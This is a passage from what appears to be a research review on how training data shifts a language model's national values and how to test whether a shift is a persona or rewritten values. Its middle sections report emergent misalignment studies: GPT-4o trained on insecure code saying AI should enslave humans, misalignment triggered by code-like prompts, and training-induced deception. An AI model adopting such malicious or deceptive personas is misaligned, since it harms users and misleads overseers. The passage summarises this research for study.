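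Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 per cent, the small model still scored near zero after 16 times as much training, when each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. At a share of 45 per cent, about 450 repetitions were enough for it to learn most of them. So a total count of tokens or repetitions can be very misleading when the share is low.

Gu and colleagues explain this with a packing problem. A model can store only so much, and training pushes it to store whatever lowers its prediction error most. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text, and a given fact comes up with probability p within them. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the average error by r × p. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by (1 − r) × s(M), where s(M) is the saving that the next bit brings to a model of capacity M. The fact is worth storing only if

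r × p > (1 − r) × s(M)

Below that point, the best use of the model's space is to store nothing about the biographies, even if they would all fit. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so s(M) is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as 1 ÷ M^1.28. In the experiment, the exponent was 1.15.

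The threshold applies to how often each fact appears, so a model can learn more when the data contains fewer different facts. When 1.28 million biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the larger model learned almost nothing from them. When the researchers kept only 720,000 of them at the same share, it answered 40 per cent of the questions about all 1.28 million people, but with 800,000 it answered 1 per cent. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so each one had to appear about once every 380 million tokens for this model to learn it.

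### Whether values should behave like facts

Random biographies are an extreme case because nothing else in the text helps to predict them, so a model has to store each one separately. Changing a value default may take very little extra capacity if the model has already learned both the foreign and the local position and only has to change which one it gives first.

Attitudes are also correlated. A model that encodes whether a text's writers are devout will predict obituaries, school news and political speeches a little better, and all those uses count towards the frequency of that one piece of information. By the packing argument, broad values such as religiosity should therefore cross the threshold early, while an isolated custom, such as bringing an odd number of flowers, should be learned much more like a person's birthplace.

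A question about someone's biography has one right answer, but a country's text contains several views on abortion, and a model trained to predict that text should roughly match their proportions. Those proportions change smoothly as local text is added to the training mix.

There could still be a threshold for norms that the original pretraining barely covered, because the model would learn them like any other new fact. Gu and colleagues also found jumps when the mix contained problems about the slope of a line, which models can't learn to solve by memorising answers, so the effect isn't confined to isolated facts. But they expect sharp transitions to be harder to see in varied text, because each piece of knowledge has its own threshold. A survey score averaged over dozens of questions could therefore rise smoothly even if each answer changed abruptly at a different point.

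The experiments with Chinese news and partisan text found shifts with no sign of a threshold in the amount of data. Neither mixed in replay data, so they couldn't test the effect of local data's share of the training mix.

### How replay changes the dose

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analysed continued pretraining in a simplified one-layer model and checked the results in larger ones. Penalising changes to the weights affected only how fast the model forgot old facts. Replay changed the state it converged to, and even a small share of replay protected much of the old knowledge. If values work the same way, the share of local text determines where a model's values would eventually settle, and the number of tokens determines how close they get. Each doubling of a run with the same mix would then shift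 the values less.

The replayed text doesn't have to come from the original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model learned several tasks one after another, such as addition and sorting, and forgot none of them when the researchers mixed in text the model had generated itself. A chat model's own text would presumably reflect its default values, so replaying it could preserve those too.

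Suppose a country continues the pretraining of a Llama model on 100 billion tokens, a quarter of them English and the rest Polish. *Dicta-LM 3.0* reports the same share of English for its Hebrew models. The number of documents can be estimated from C4, a common collection of English web pages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that C4 has about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, or 427 tokens per document. The same document would take about 1,216 tokens in Polish, because Llama's tokenizer cuts Polish words into more pieces. Suppose also that one document in 100,000 says whether adult children should take in their ageing parents, and that the Polish and English texts tend to give opposite answers.

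| | Polish text | Replayed English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 75 billion | 25 billion |
| Documents | About 62 million | About 59 million |
| Statements of the norm | About 620 | About 590 |

Polish makes up three quarters of the tokens but barely more than half of the statements. The model could also fit both sets by answering one way in Polish and the other way in English.

The Polish norm appears about once every 160 million tokens, often enough for the larger of the two biography models to learn it. A norm ten times rarer would be too rare for that model but not for one with 8 billion parameters, which could learn a fact that appears only once every 12 billion tokens or so if the measured exponent holds. This is a long extrapolation from small models and invented biographies, but it suggests that in a run of this size, most norms make up a large enough share of the data to be learned,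 and that competition from the English statements matters more than that share.

For a small language, the number of times the corpus states a norm is the tighter limit. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, the Arabic variety spoken in Mauritania. Its continued-pretraining corpus has 11,629 documents and about 20.9 million tokens. A norm stated in one document in 100,000 would most likely be missing from a corpus of that size, and one stated in one document in 1,000 would appear only about a dozen times.

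The share of text from local sources can also be smaller than the share in the local language. For Chichewa and Māori, *BYOL* (2026) used equal parts of text from local-language sources, English text, and English text translated into the local language. Two thirds of the 433 million tokens in the Chichewa mix were in Chichewa, but only a third, about 144 million, came from Chichewa sources. GPT-5 had rewritten that third to improve its quality.

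A country can't simply raise the local share until its norms win. When Gu and colleagues continued the pretraining of a model with Wikipedia biographies at a share of 20 per cent, they had to stop after 20 billion tokens because its predictions of general text had become too poor. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of replay during training by measuring this damage:

forgetting on a text = the model's current loss − the original model's loss

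The measure detects only what the replay texts cover. A national project could apply it to texts that state foreign norms to check whether its replay is preserving the old default.

### Small doses that switch a persona

The most abrupt changes of character from small amounts of data appear in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on a developer's post-training.

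The share of bad data needed to visibly shift a model's values varies a great deal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75 per cent of the examples had to be bad.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. On plain questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the examples. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate was 22 per cent for models trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 25 per cent for those trained on 90 per cent. For the same models, the threshold thus seems to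 be above 90 per cent on plain questions and below 20 per cent on prompts that ask for a code-like format. A national persona learned from a mixed instruction set could be just as conditional, appearing only when a question looks Polish.

Much smaller shares sometimes matter. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to an ordinary instruction dataset. When the bad advice made up 1 per cent of the data, the honesty score fell by 25 per cent for a Qwen model and by 8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. They also report that deception clearly increased in Qwen at 2 per cent, but in Llama only at around 30 per cent.

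The Llama threshold is doubtful. Llama's deception rate was 25.7 per cent with no bad advice, 30.6 per cent with a 30 per cent share of bad advice, and 26.7 per cent with a 50 per cent share. The percentages suggest a test of about 180 questions, so the rise at the 30 per cent share is about nine answers. Qwen's rate went from 18.9 per cent to 22.8, 25.0, 26.1 and 26.3 as the share grew to 20 per cent, so it seems to rise early and then level off. Similarly, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that lowering the share of bad examples from 50 per cent made models only slightly more honest.

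In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured data by the number of examples rather than its share of the training set. They trained 12 open models on about 5,400 insecure coding answers and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from a control came after roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. By then the models had, on average, learned 93 per cent of the coding task. Detecting a small difference takes many test answers, so the change may have begun earlier.

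These results support the idea that a few thousand examples can select a character the model already has. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned training strengthens internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and adjusting such features in misaligned models returned their behaviour almost to normal. The researchers searched pretraining documents for the sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

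A Polish persona is harder to instill in a model than a villainous one, because fiction is full of villains who behave badly in every area of life, whereas Polish and American assistants would agree on most questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also explores a rival explanation for the switch, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. If that is right, the switch is a poor guide to how a healthy model would adopt a national character.

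### How few examples undo the switch

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code were then enough to reduce its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar number of examples of good health advice, a subject the insecure code didn't cover, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. If national values behaved like this, a small amount of ordinary foreign data added late could hide the effect of a local dataset fifty times its size.

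Some of these reversals may be less impressive than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first reversed a Qwen model's misalignment with only 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared. They also found that the sudden turn in the model's weights reported in earlier work didn't reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

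A model that gives no misaligned answers to plain questions may still have the misaligned character. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 ordinary examples. Misaligned answers to plain questions almost vanished, but they still appeared 0.41 per cent of the time with the code-like prompt.

None of these studies gradually increased the amount of data used for the first shift to find when it becomes hard to reverse. They show that a shift made with 6,000 examples can be easy to suppress, but not whether one made with 60,000 or 6 million would last. The rebound towards pretraining that elasticity predicts raises the same question.

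### How a score can create a jump

A score with a fixed minimum and maximum can make steady change look sudden. Suppose a model answers 100 identical two-option questions, and each thousand local examples raises the log odds of the local answer by 1. The multiple-choice score takes the option the model gives the higher probability as its answer. The win rate comes from a judge who compares the model's free answers with the original model's and notices every change in tone.

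| Local examples | Log odds | Probability of the local answer | Multiple-choice score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 23% | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | −0.2 | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 3,000 | +0.8 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | +1.8 | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The multiple-choice score suggests a threshold between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, while the win rate suggests that all the change came in the first thousand. But the model itself changed by the same amount with each addition of data. Both curves would be less abrupt in practice, because real questions start from different odds and real judges miss things, but they would still distort the model's steady change.

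*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general point in a formula. If Z is a continuous score and τ the cut-off for success, a test reports only

A = P(Z > τ)

and A can jump while Z changes gradually. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument against claims that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed that sharp jumps in accuracy could become smooth curves when one measured the probabilities of the right tokens instead.

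The misalignment studies use such cut-offs. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. A fall from 90 to 35 would therefore leave the reported rate unchanged. Betley and colleagues also tracked the probabilities that a Qwen model assigned to misaligned choices, and found that they rose steadily through much of training.

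*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar gap between the two kinds of measurement. Judges classed 27 to 35 per cent of three models' answers as misaligned, yet each model had shifted towards the misaligned answer in at least 49 of 50 fixed pairs. The pairs came from one of the models' own outputs, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the internal feature for a toxic persona grew stronger when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

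Some jumps still appear when the measurement is better. Gu and colleagues saw their jump in the models' loss as well as in the share of right answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on exam questions began to improve once pretraining loss fell to a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability of the correct answer.

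Random variation between training runs can also look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained identically except for the random seed fell into two separate groups, including on a continuous measure. If 2,000 examples shift a model in three runs out of ten and 4,000 do so in seven out of ten, a researcher who does one run at each size could easily see an apparent threshold between them.

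### The curve that would show a threshold

A good test would plot dose against a continuous measure of the default, such as the log odds of the local answer when the prompt names no country. It would need several seeds per dose, questions in two languages, and a neutral-text control. For instruction tuning, eight doses doubling from 100 to 12,800 examples, with five seeds per dose and a control for each run, would take 80 fairly short runs. For continued pretraining, the test would also have to vary the local share of the data while keeping the number of local tokens fixed, to separate the effects of share and quantity.

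Each meaning of threshold would leave a different mark:

- If there is a least effective dose, the local models would match the controls up to some amount and then pull away. A curve that rises from the smallest dose would mean that the "least data" is only the least the test can detect.
- If the share matters as it does for biographies, the curve would stay flat below some share however long training lasted.
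- If a shift can become permanent, the fraction that survives a fixed amount of later neutral training would climb steeply at some dose.

Ratings of everyday norms would make a good outcome measure because they are graded and cover much more than politics. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses average ratings of 150 situations from 90 societies. On average, the four models it tested estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. An amount of local data that only brought out what a model had already learned about a country might therefore leave the model well short of that country's actual norms.

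The test should track the spread of answers as well as their average. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey made models 8 to 15 percentage points better at predicting people's answers, but the models' answers became more uniform than real people's.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that measures how a model's national values shift as the amount of data increases. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* compares models before and after training on a fixed amount of data. Adilazuarda and colleagues also used fixed amounts, only about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles per culture. Xu and colleagues varied the number of examples but named the country in every test. The Chinese news experiment comes closest, but it covered opinions about only one government, and most of the rise came before its first checkpoint.

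## Tests that tell a selected persona from rewritten values

Most experiments so far measured how far a model's answers moved, and few checked how firmly the new answers held. Researchers can derive a test of firmness from each of the four criteria for value rewriting, and they can also examine a model's internal activity. Models trained on small amounts of data have done well on the language test and unevenly on the behaviour test. Much of the other evidence comes from work on personality traits, film reviews and false facts, so it is more useful for designing tests of a national model than for predicting the results.

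### No cue in the prompt

The basic test is to ask the model about its values without naming a country or persona. Some country-specific studies, including CultureSPA, never did this after training. In a stricter version, the questions are also about subjects the training data didn't cover, and they come late in a long conversation.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied the change of subject. They fine-tuned five chat models on answers that showed one trait in one subject, such as unsafe advice about medicine or excessive flattery in reply to legal questions. They then counted how often the trait appeared in other subjects. The runs differed in dataset size, learning rate and number of passes, but the two rates were related in much the same way across models:

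Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. With invented values of 0.6 for β and −0.5 for α, a model that shows the trait in 50 per cent of its answers on the trained subject shows it in 31 per cent of its answers elsewhere. A model that shows the trait in 98 per cent of its answers on the trained subject shows it in 77 per cent elsewhere.

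Flattery spread almost completely, appearing at about the same rate in new subjects as in the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less, and how much it spread depended on the pair of subjects and sometimes on the model. When models trained on extreme sports were tested on medicine, β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Training only the last three layers also lowered β for unsafe advice, so a model can learn a trait thoroughly in one subject and still show much less of it elsewhere.

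It isn't clear whether national values would spread like flattery or like unsafe advice. If they follow either kind of line, a project that trained on questions about family could estimate how local its model's answers on religion would be. A weak result on religion might then mean only that the model hadn't fully learned the family examples.

Values that come only from a prompt tend to fade in long conversations. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers used the first message to set how strongly a model should favour benevolence, then asked it 100 questions in a row. Its answers drifted towards neutral whether they had set the value high or low. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured personality traits and found that a model playing a character gradually became more like the same model with no character to play, particularly in conversations where it had a task to complete.

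A tester could look for a Polish model's default by telling it to answer as an American and then talking to it at length about other things. If its answers drift back to Polish ones, the local default is probably more than a reaction to questions that look Polish.

Not every study finds much fading. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave personas profiles from the World Values Survey and had them hold repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 per cent of the personas played by GPT-4o changed position, as did 6.4 per cent of those played by a small Gemma model. But the measure takes the first two conversations as the starting point, so a persona that never matched its profile would count as stable. Many personas with moderate profiles did come out closer to the traditional and survival ends of the scales.

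Trained characters seem to hold up better than prompted ones. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three open models to adopt 11 characters, from humorous to malevolent, and report that this shaped the models more effectively than a system prompt did. In the simulated civic meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuning reduced the average drift in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080, though it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons. The kind of training may also matter, which is relevant to national instruction tuning because it trains by imitation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that characters trained with rewards stayed consistent in longer dialogues, while those trained by imitation tended to drift.

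The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked how close three open models stayed to their usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close when the user wanted help with code or writing, and moved away when the user was in distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted how close a model was fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change since the previous turn poorly. People tend to bring up death, marriage and faith in emotional conversations, so a local default that holds in a short questionnaire could fail in those conversations.

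A model that passes all of these tests may still only have a new persona. Failure is easier to interpret, because a shift that disappears when the cue is removed can't be a rewriting of values.

### The same shift in other languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested whether opinions trained in one language carry over to others. They began with 15 multilingual chat models and 239 statements from European voting advice tools, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough when the wording changed to be worth analysing. Their overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages, although their answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection somewhat more.

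The researchers then trained two of the six models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, in English only. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos and used each one twice, with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 20,000 examples. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. For the right-wing version, the preferences were reversed. They trained the models with DPO, the method Bhatia and colleagues used to turn a model for or against abortion.

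On most issues, the models' opinions moved in the trained direction by similar amounts in all five languages. The languages differed significantly only in the right-wing Llama's views on the welfare state. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because the models started out left-leaning. When the researchers asked for short opinionated texts instead of agreement or disagreement, the right-wing versions were less left-leaning than the originals, but almost all the models still leaned left. The training had apparently shifted free writing less than multiple-choice answers.

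So a small dose can pass the language test. The continued-pretraining experiment with Chinese news had a different result, since English answers moved less than Chinese ones. Several things could explain the contrast:

- Weeber and colleagues trained in English, which dominates pretraining, and tested in other languages. A national project does the reverse.
- Their five languages are all Western, share an alphabet and have plenty of text online. Chinese and English have much less in common.
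- Preference pairs train the act of agreeing or disagreeing directly, whereas an opinion in a news article has to carry over from running text to answers.

Researchers could check whether the form of the data matters by training two copies of a base model on the same Polish opinions, one on preference pairs and the other on plain text, and testing both in Polish and English. Repeating the experiment with the opinions translated into English would show whether the training language matters.

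A useful summary would be the shift in the other language divided by the shift in the training language, each measured from the original model's answers in the same language.

The persona account predicts that the model will pass this test, since a selected character should have the same opinions in every language, so a pass is only weak evidence that the values were rewritten. Failing suggests that the new opinions are tied to the language, and the fair comparison is again with the original model. On European politics, the six models had nearly the same defaults in every language, so if a national model expressed local views only in Polish, those views would be less firmly established than the original model's were.

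### Behaviour as well as survey answers

A model could learn to answer questionnaires as a Pole would but still give advice as an American would. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap in *Survey-to-Behavior* by training models only on survey ratings and then testing them on other tasks.

The researchers used 594 short statements expressing 20 values, such as tradition, wealth and loyalty to friends. They combined these with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 items, each telling the model to rate a statement from 1 to 6. In each run, they lowered the ratings for one value, kept the model's own ratings for the rest, and trained the model to answer with the single digit. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on its own unaltered ratings, to isolate the effect of changing the value.

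In all three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B), ratings for the targeted value fell by about 2 points on statements kept out of training. Ratings for the other values moved by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

To test behaviour, Nie and colleagues used 4,335 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used GPT-4o to label each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that people with a strong or weak commitment to it would give. The score adds the fall in the probability of the old verdict to the rise in the probability of the new one. It averaged 11.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Llama and 0.9 for Falcon. This counts most of the moved probability twice, so Qwen's verdicts shifted by about 6 points.

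The averages hide large differences between values. In this table, each cell gives Llama, Qwen and Falcon in that order, and a negative shift is in the wrong direction:

| Value trained down | Posts | Fall in survey rating | Shift in verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and justice | 500 | 1.3 / 1.2 / 1.2 | 5.2 / 32.6 / 6.1 |
| Personal security | 500 | 1.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 5.3 / 34.4 / −6.4 |
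| Reliability towards friends | 500 | 2.1 / 1.5 / 1.7 | 5.4 / 16.4 / 1.3 |
| Obedience to rules | 333 | 2.2 / 2.1 / 2.1 | 0.0 / −0.5 / −1.3 |
| Tolerance | 493 | 1.4 / 2.8 / 2.1 | −2.5 / −4.7 / 3.3 |
| Tradition | 31 | 2.5 / 2.6 / 1.3 | −1.0 / −6.8 / 2.5 |

The survey results hardly predict the verdicts. Tradition, tolerance and obedience are the values in this list closest to what national value surveys measure. Their ratings fell, but the verdicts barely moved or went the wrong way. Only 31 posts were about tradition, so that result is weak evidence. Some failures may also come from a mismatch between the training statements and the posts. For example, the statements on politeness covered things like saying "please", while the corresponding posts were about difficult relationships.

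The researchers also trained each model on a profile of several changed values, then had it play 134 text adventure games. A player choosing at random would score 100 on these games. With a profile meant to reduce power-seeking, Qwen's power-seeking score fell from 128 to 102, and its score for harm to other characters' welfare fell from 194 to 102. But the whole fall in power-seeking was in one of its four components, labelled "utility". The scores for the other three, money, physical power and social power, rose slightly, and the score for moral violations stayed at 97.

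Llama's results are harder to attribute to its values. All four profiles, including the one designed to reduce moral violations, raised its violations and lowered its game score. Both changes brought it closer to random play, so the training may have just made it a worse player. Falcon hardly changed. A few hundred statements can therefore affect behaviour well outside a survey, but the effect was clear in only one of the three models.

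There is less evidence on larger doses. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted short first-person reflections in which an assistant with a fixed set of principles commented on the text. The reflections totaled about 2.7 billion tokens. One model's training included them throughout, while another's included them only in midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training.

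The timing of the reflections made a large difference to the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The model trained with reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values and chose the risky option less often. The model that saw them late ranked learning and creativity highest, like the models with no reflections, and its choices were no safer, though it became better at refusing harmful requests. The gap in risky choices between early and late training was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger one.

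This is discouraging for national projects, which can only add their text late. It also conflicts with the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents about AI worked almost as well at the end of training. The results may differ because those documents described AI systems facing choices much like those in the test, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the persona in the reflections. The persona account would predict the same for a Polish model tuned on translated American answers.

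A pass on behaviour rules out a model that has only learned to answer questionnaires, but not a well-learned persona.

### Survival of further training

Ji and colleagues used film reviews to test how quickly further training reverses a trained shift. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. To score a model, they gave it the first few tokens of a review, let it write the rest, and used a classifier to measure how often the result was positive.

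Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once negative training began and ended lower. Most of the fall came early, and then the scores levelled off. Ji and colleagues call the early fall rebound, a quick return towards what the model learned in pretraining. They attribute the levelling off to resistance, the tendency of a model near its pretrained state to stay there. The early fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

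Here, tuning on ten times as many examples led to a faster reversal. This is hard to reconcile with the elasticity theorem, which implies that a larger tuning set should be harder to displace. If national values behaved the same way, commissioning 10,000 local examples instead of 1,000 would shift the model's default further, but the shift would not last longer.

The experiment may not show a return to pretraining, because negative reviews teach the opposite of positive ones, while the fourth criterion concerns training with no bearing on values. A large model may lose its positive tone quickly because it learns quickly from any examples. The scores might also level off only because the share of positive reviews can't fall below zero. To show a return to pretraining, the scores would have to settle near the original model's share after both negative and neutral training.

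National models are sometimes trained in the opposite direction, though. A Polish model tuned further on a foreign chat dataset learns from answers with foreign stances, and the film reviews are a reasonable, if exaggerated, comparison for that case.

*Objective Matters* (2026) used training closer to neutral, fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and measuring its agreement with statements that express narcissism and related traits. After small and medium amounts of training, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. After more training, agreement rose most with ordinary fine-tuning and less with methods that keep a model's outputs near their starting point. But a large developer had established this model's default persona through extensive post-training. A default persona established with 5,000 local examples could be less stable.

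Repeated training is unlikely to strengthen a weak default by itself. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits mostly persisted or faded over successive rounds of fine-tuning on synthetic data. Only continual preference optimisation could amplify them while keeping the model coherent, and that effect disappeared when each round restarted from the base model. Other results differ on whether the effects of earlier training still show after further training. Training on a small set of harmless examples hid GPT-4o's misaligned persona, but the influence of documents about AI outlasted long post-training.

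A proper test would give the local model and the original the same neutral training, such as arithmetic, and compare them before and after:

retained share = (local − original, after neutral training) ÷ (local − original, before it)

Suppose the original model gives the local answer 30 per cent of the time and the local model 70 per cent. After both are trained on arithmetic, the figures are 34 and 58 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 24, so 60 per cent of the shift remains. If the original model had not been trained on arithmetic too, a researcher would compare 58 with the old 30 and report that 70 per cent remained. Researchers should also vary the amount of arithmetic training, because a shift might survive a thousand updates but not ten thousand.

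If most of the shift in values survived long neutral training, that would be fairly good evidence of rewriting, but losing most of it wouldn't prove that the shift was only a persona, since models also forget facts they had really learned.

### Evidence from inside the model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed the most thorough tests of depth, though for facts rather than values. The tests check whether a model trained on a falsehood believes it or only repeats it. For each of 24 false claims, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they had a language model write 40,000 documents in which the claim was true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and a technique that edits particular weights directly.

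The behavioural tests measured whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the claim under pressure. In one pressure test, the prompt said that the model's recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model mostly kept to claims it had learned from documents, except for absurd ones such as a different law of gravity. It often abandoned claims given in a prompt, and weight editing did poorly throughout.

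As a control, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. The same comparison would work for values. A tester could tell the original model to pretend to be Polish, then ask both it and the national model to set aside what they had been taught. If both returned to foreign answers, the national model would seem to have only adopted a persona. If only the original model did, the national model's local values would seem to be more than a persona.

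The researchers examined the models' internals with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classed most of the implanted claims as true. It did the same for prompted claims, even though models gave those up under pressure, so this kind of probe can't establish depth on its own. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from genuine truths, caught most of them. It missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

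Implanting a claim usually took only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At the same rate, a hundred unrelated positions would need 100 to 500 million tokens, although related values would presumably reinforce one another. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied barely changed the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in other contexts. A value survey could therefore give similar results for a repetitive local dataset and a varied one. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to normative beliefs, and a truth probe has no obvious equivalent for a question like whether abortion is justifiable.

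Persona directions are a more natural tool for values. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed them by having a model write in a trait and in its opposite:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with the opposite

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should then strengthen the trait. The researchers did this for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from the base model still worked on the finished chat model. Preference optimisation had made evil and flattery rarer in the model's answers without removing the directions. The results were similar in Apertus, a multilingual model.

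This fits persona selection, but the traits developed at different speeds. The direction for evil, a trait common online, reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of training. A national character from a country with little text online might develop slowly, as humour did.

Lu and colleagues found that the assistant character also has values. When they added the assistant's direction to two base models, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose significantly less often. Part of a foreign model's secular default may therefore come from the kind of person an assistant resembles, regardless of nationality. Local data would have to change that association as well as the assistant's nationality.

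No one seems to have published such directions for national characters. One could extract a Polish direction from the foreign base model and measure how much of the change after local training lies along it. A large share would suggest that training selected an existing persona, but a small share would be harder to interpret, because the earliest directions in OLMo 3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones and still produced the same traits. One could also extract the foreign assistant's direction and measure how hard the national model has to be pushed along it before the old answers return, using random directions as a control.

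### Results by dose

None of these experiments trained a model on billions of tokens of national text. Any result in the last column comes from a smaller amount or a different kind of plain text.

| Test | Small dose (up to tens of thousands of examples) | Large dose (billions of tokens of national text) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, new subjects | Untested for national values; flattery and unsafe advice spread predictably | Untested |
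| No cue, long conversations | Untested for national values; trained characters drift less than prompted ones | Untested |
| Other languages | Passed for political opinions trained in English; untested from a local language into English | Untested; up to 33 million tokens of Chinese news moved English answers less than Chinese ones |
| Behaviour | Passed in part, clearly in one model of three | Untested; 2.7 billion tokens of reflections added late did not change choices in dilemmas |
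| Neutral further training | Untested for national values; opposite training quickly reversed a shift in film reviews | Untested; the effect of documents about AI survived post-training |
| Inside the model | Untested | Untested; some false facts learned from 20 million tokens looked like genuine knowledge to a strict probe |

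## What released national models show

Indian companies and research groups have released several models adapted from foreign ones, at least one after continued pretraining on tens of billions of tokens. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues tested the values of six such models. On 94 poll questions asked in English, none of the six leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned significantly towards American opinion.

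### Six Indian models on the cultural map

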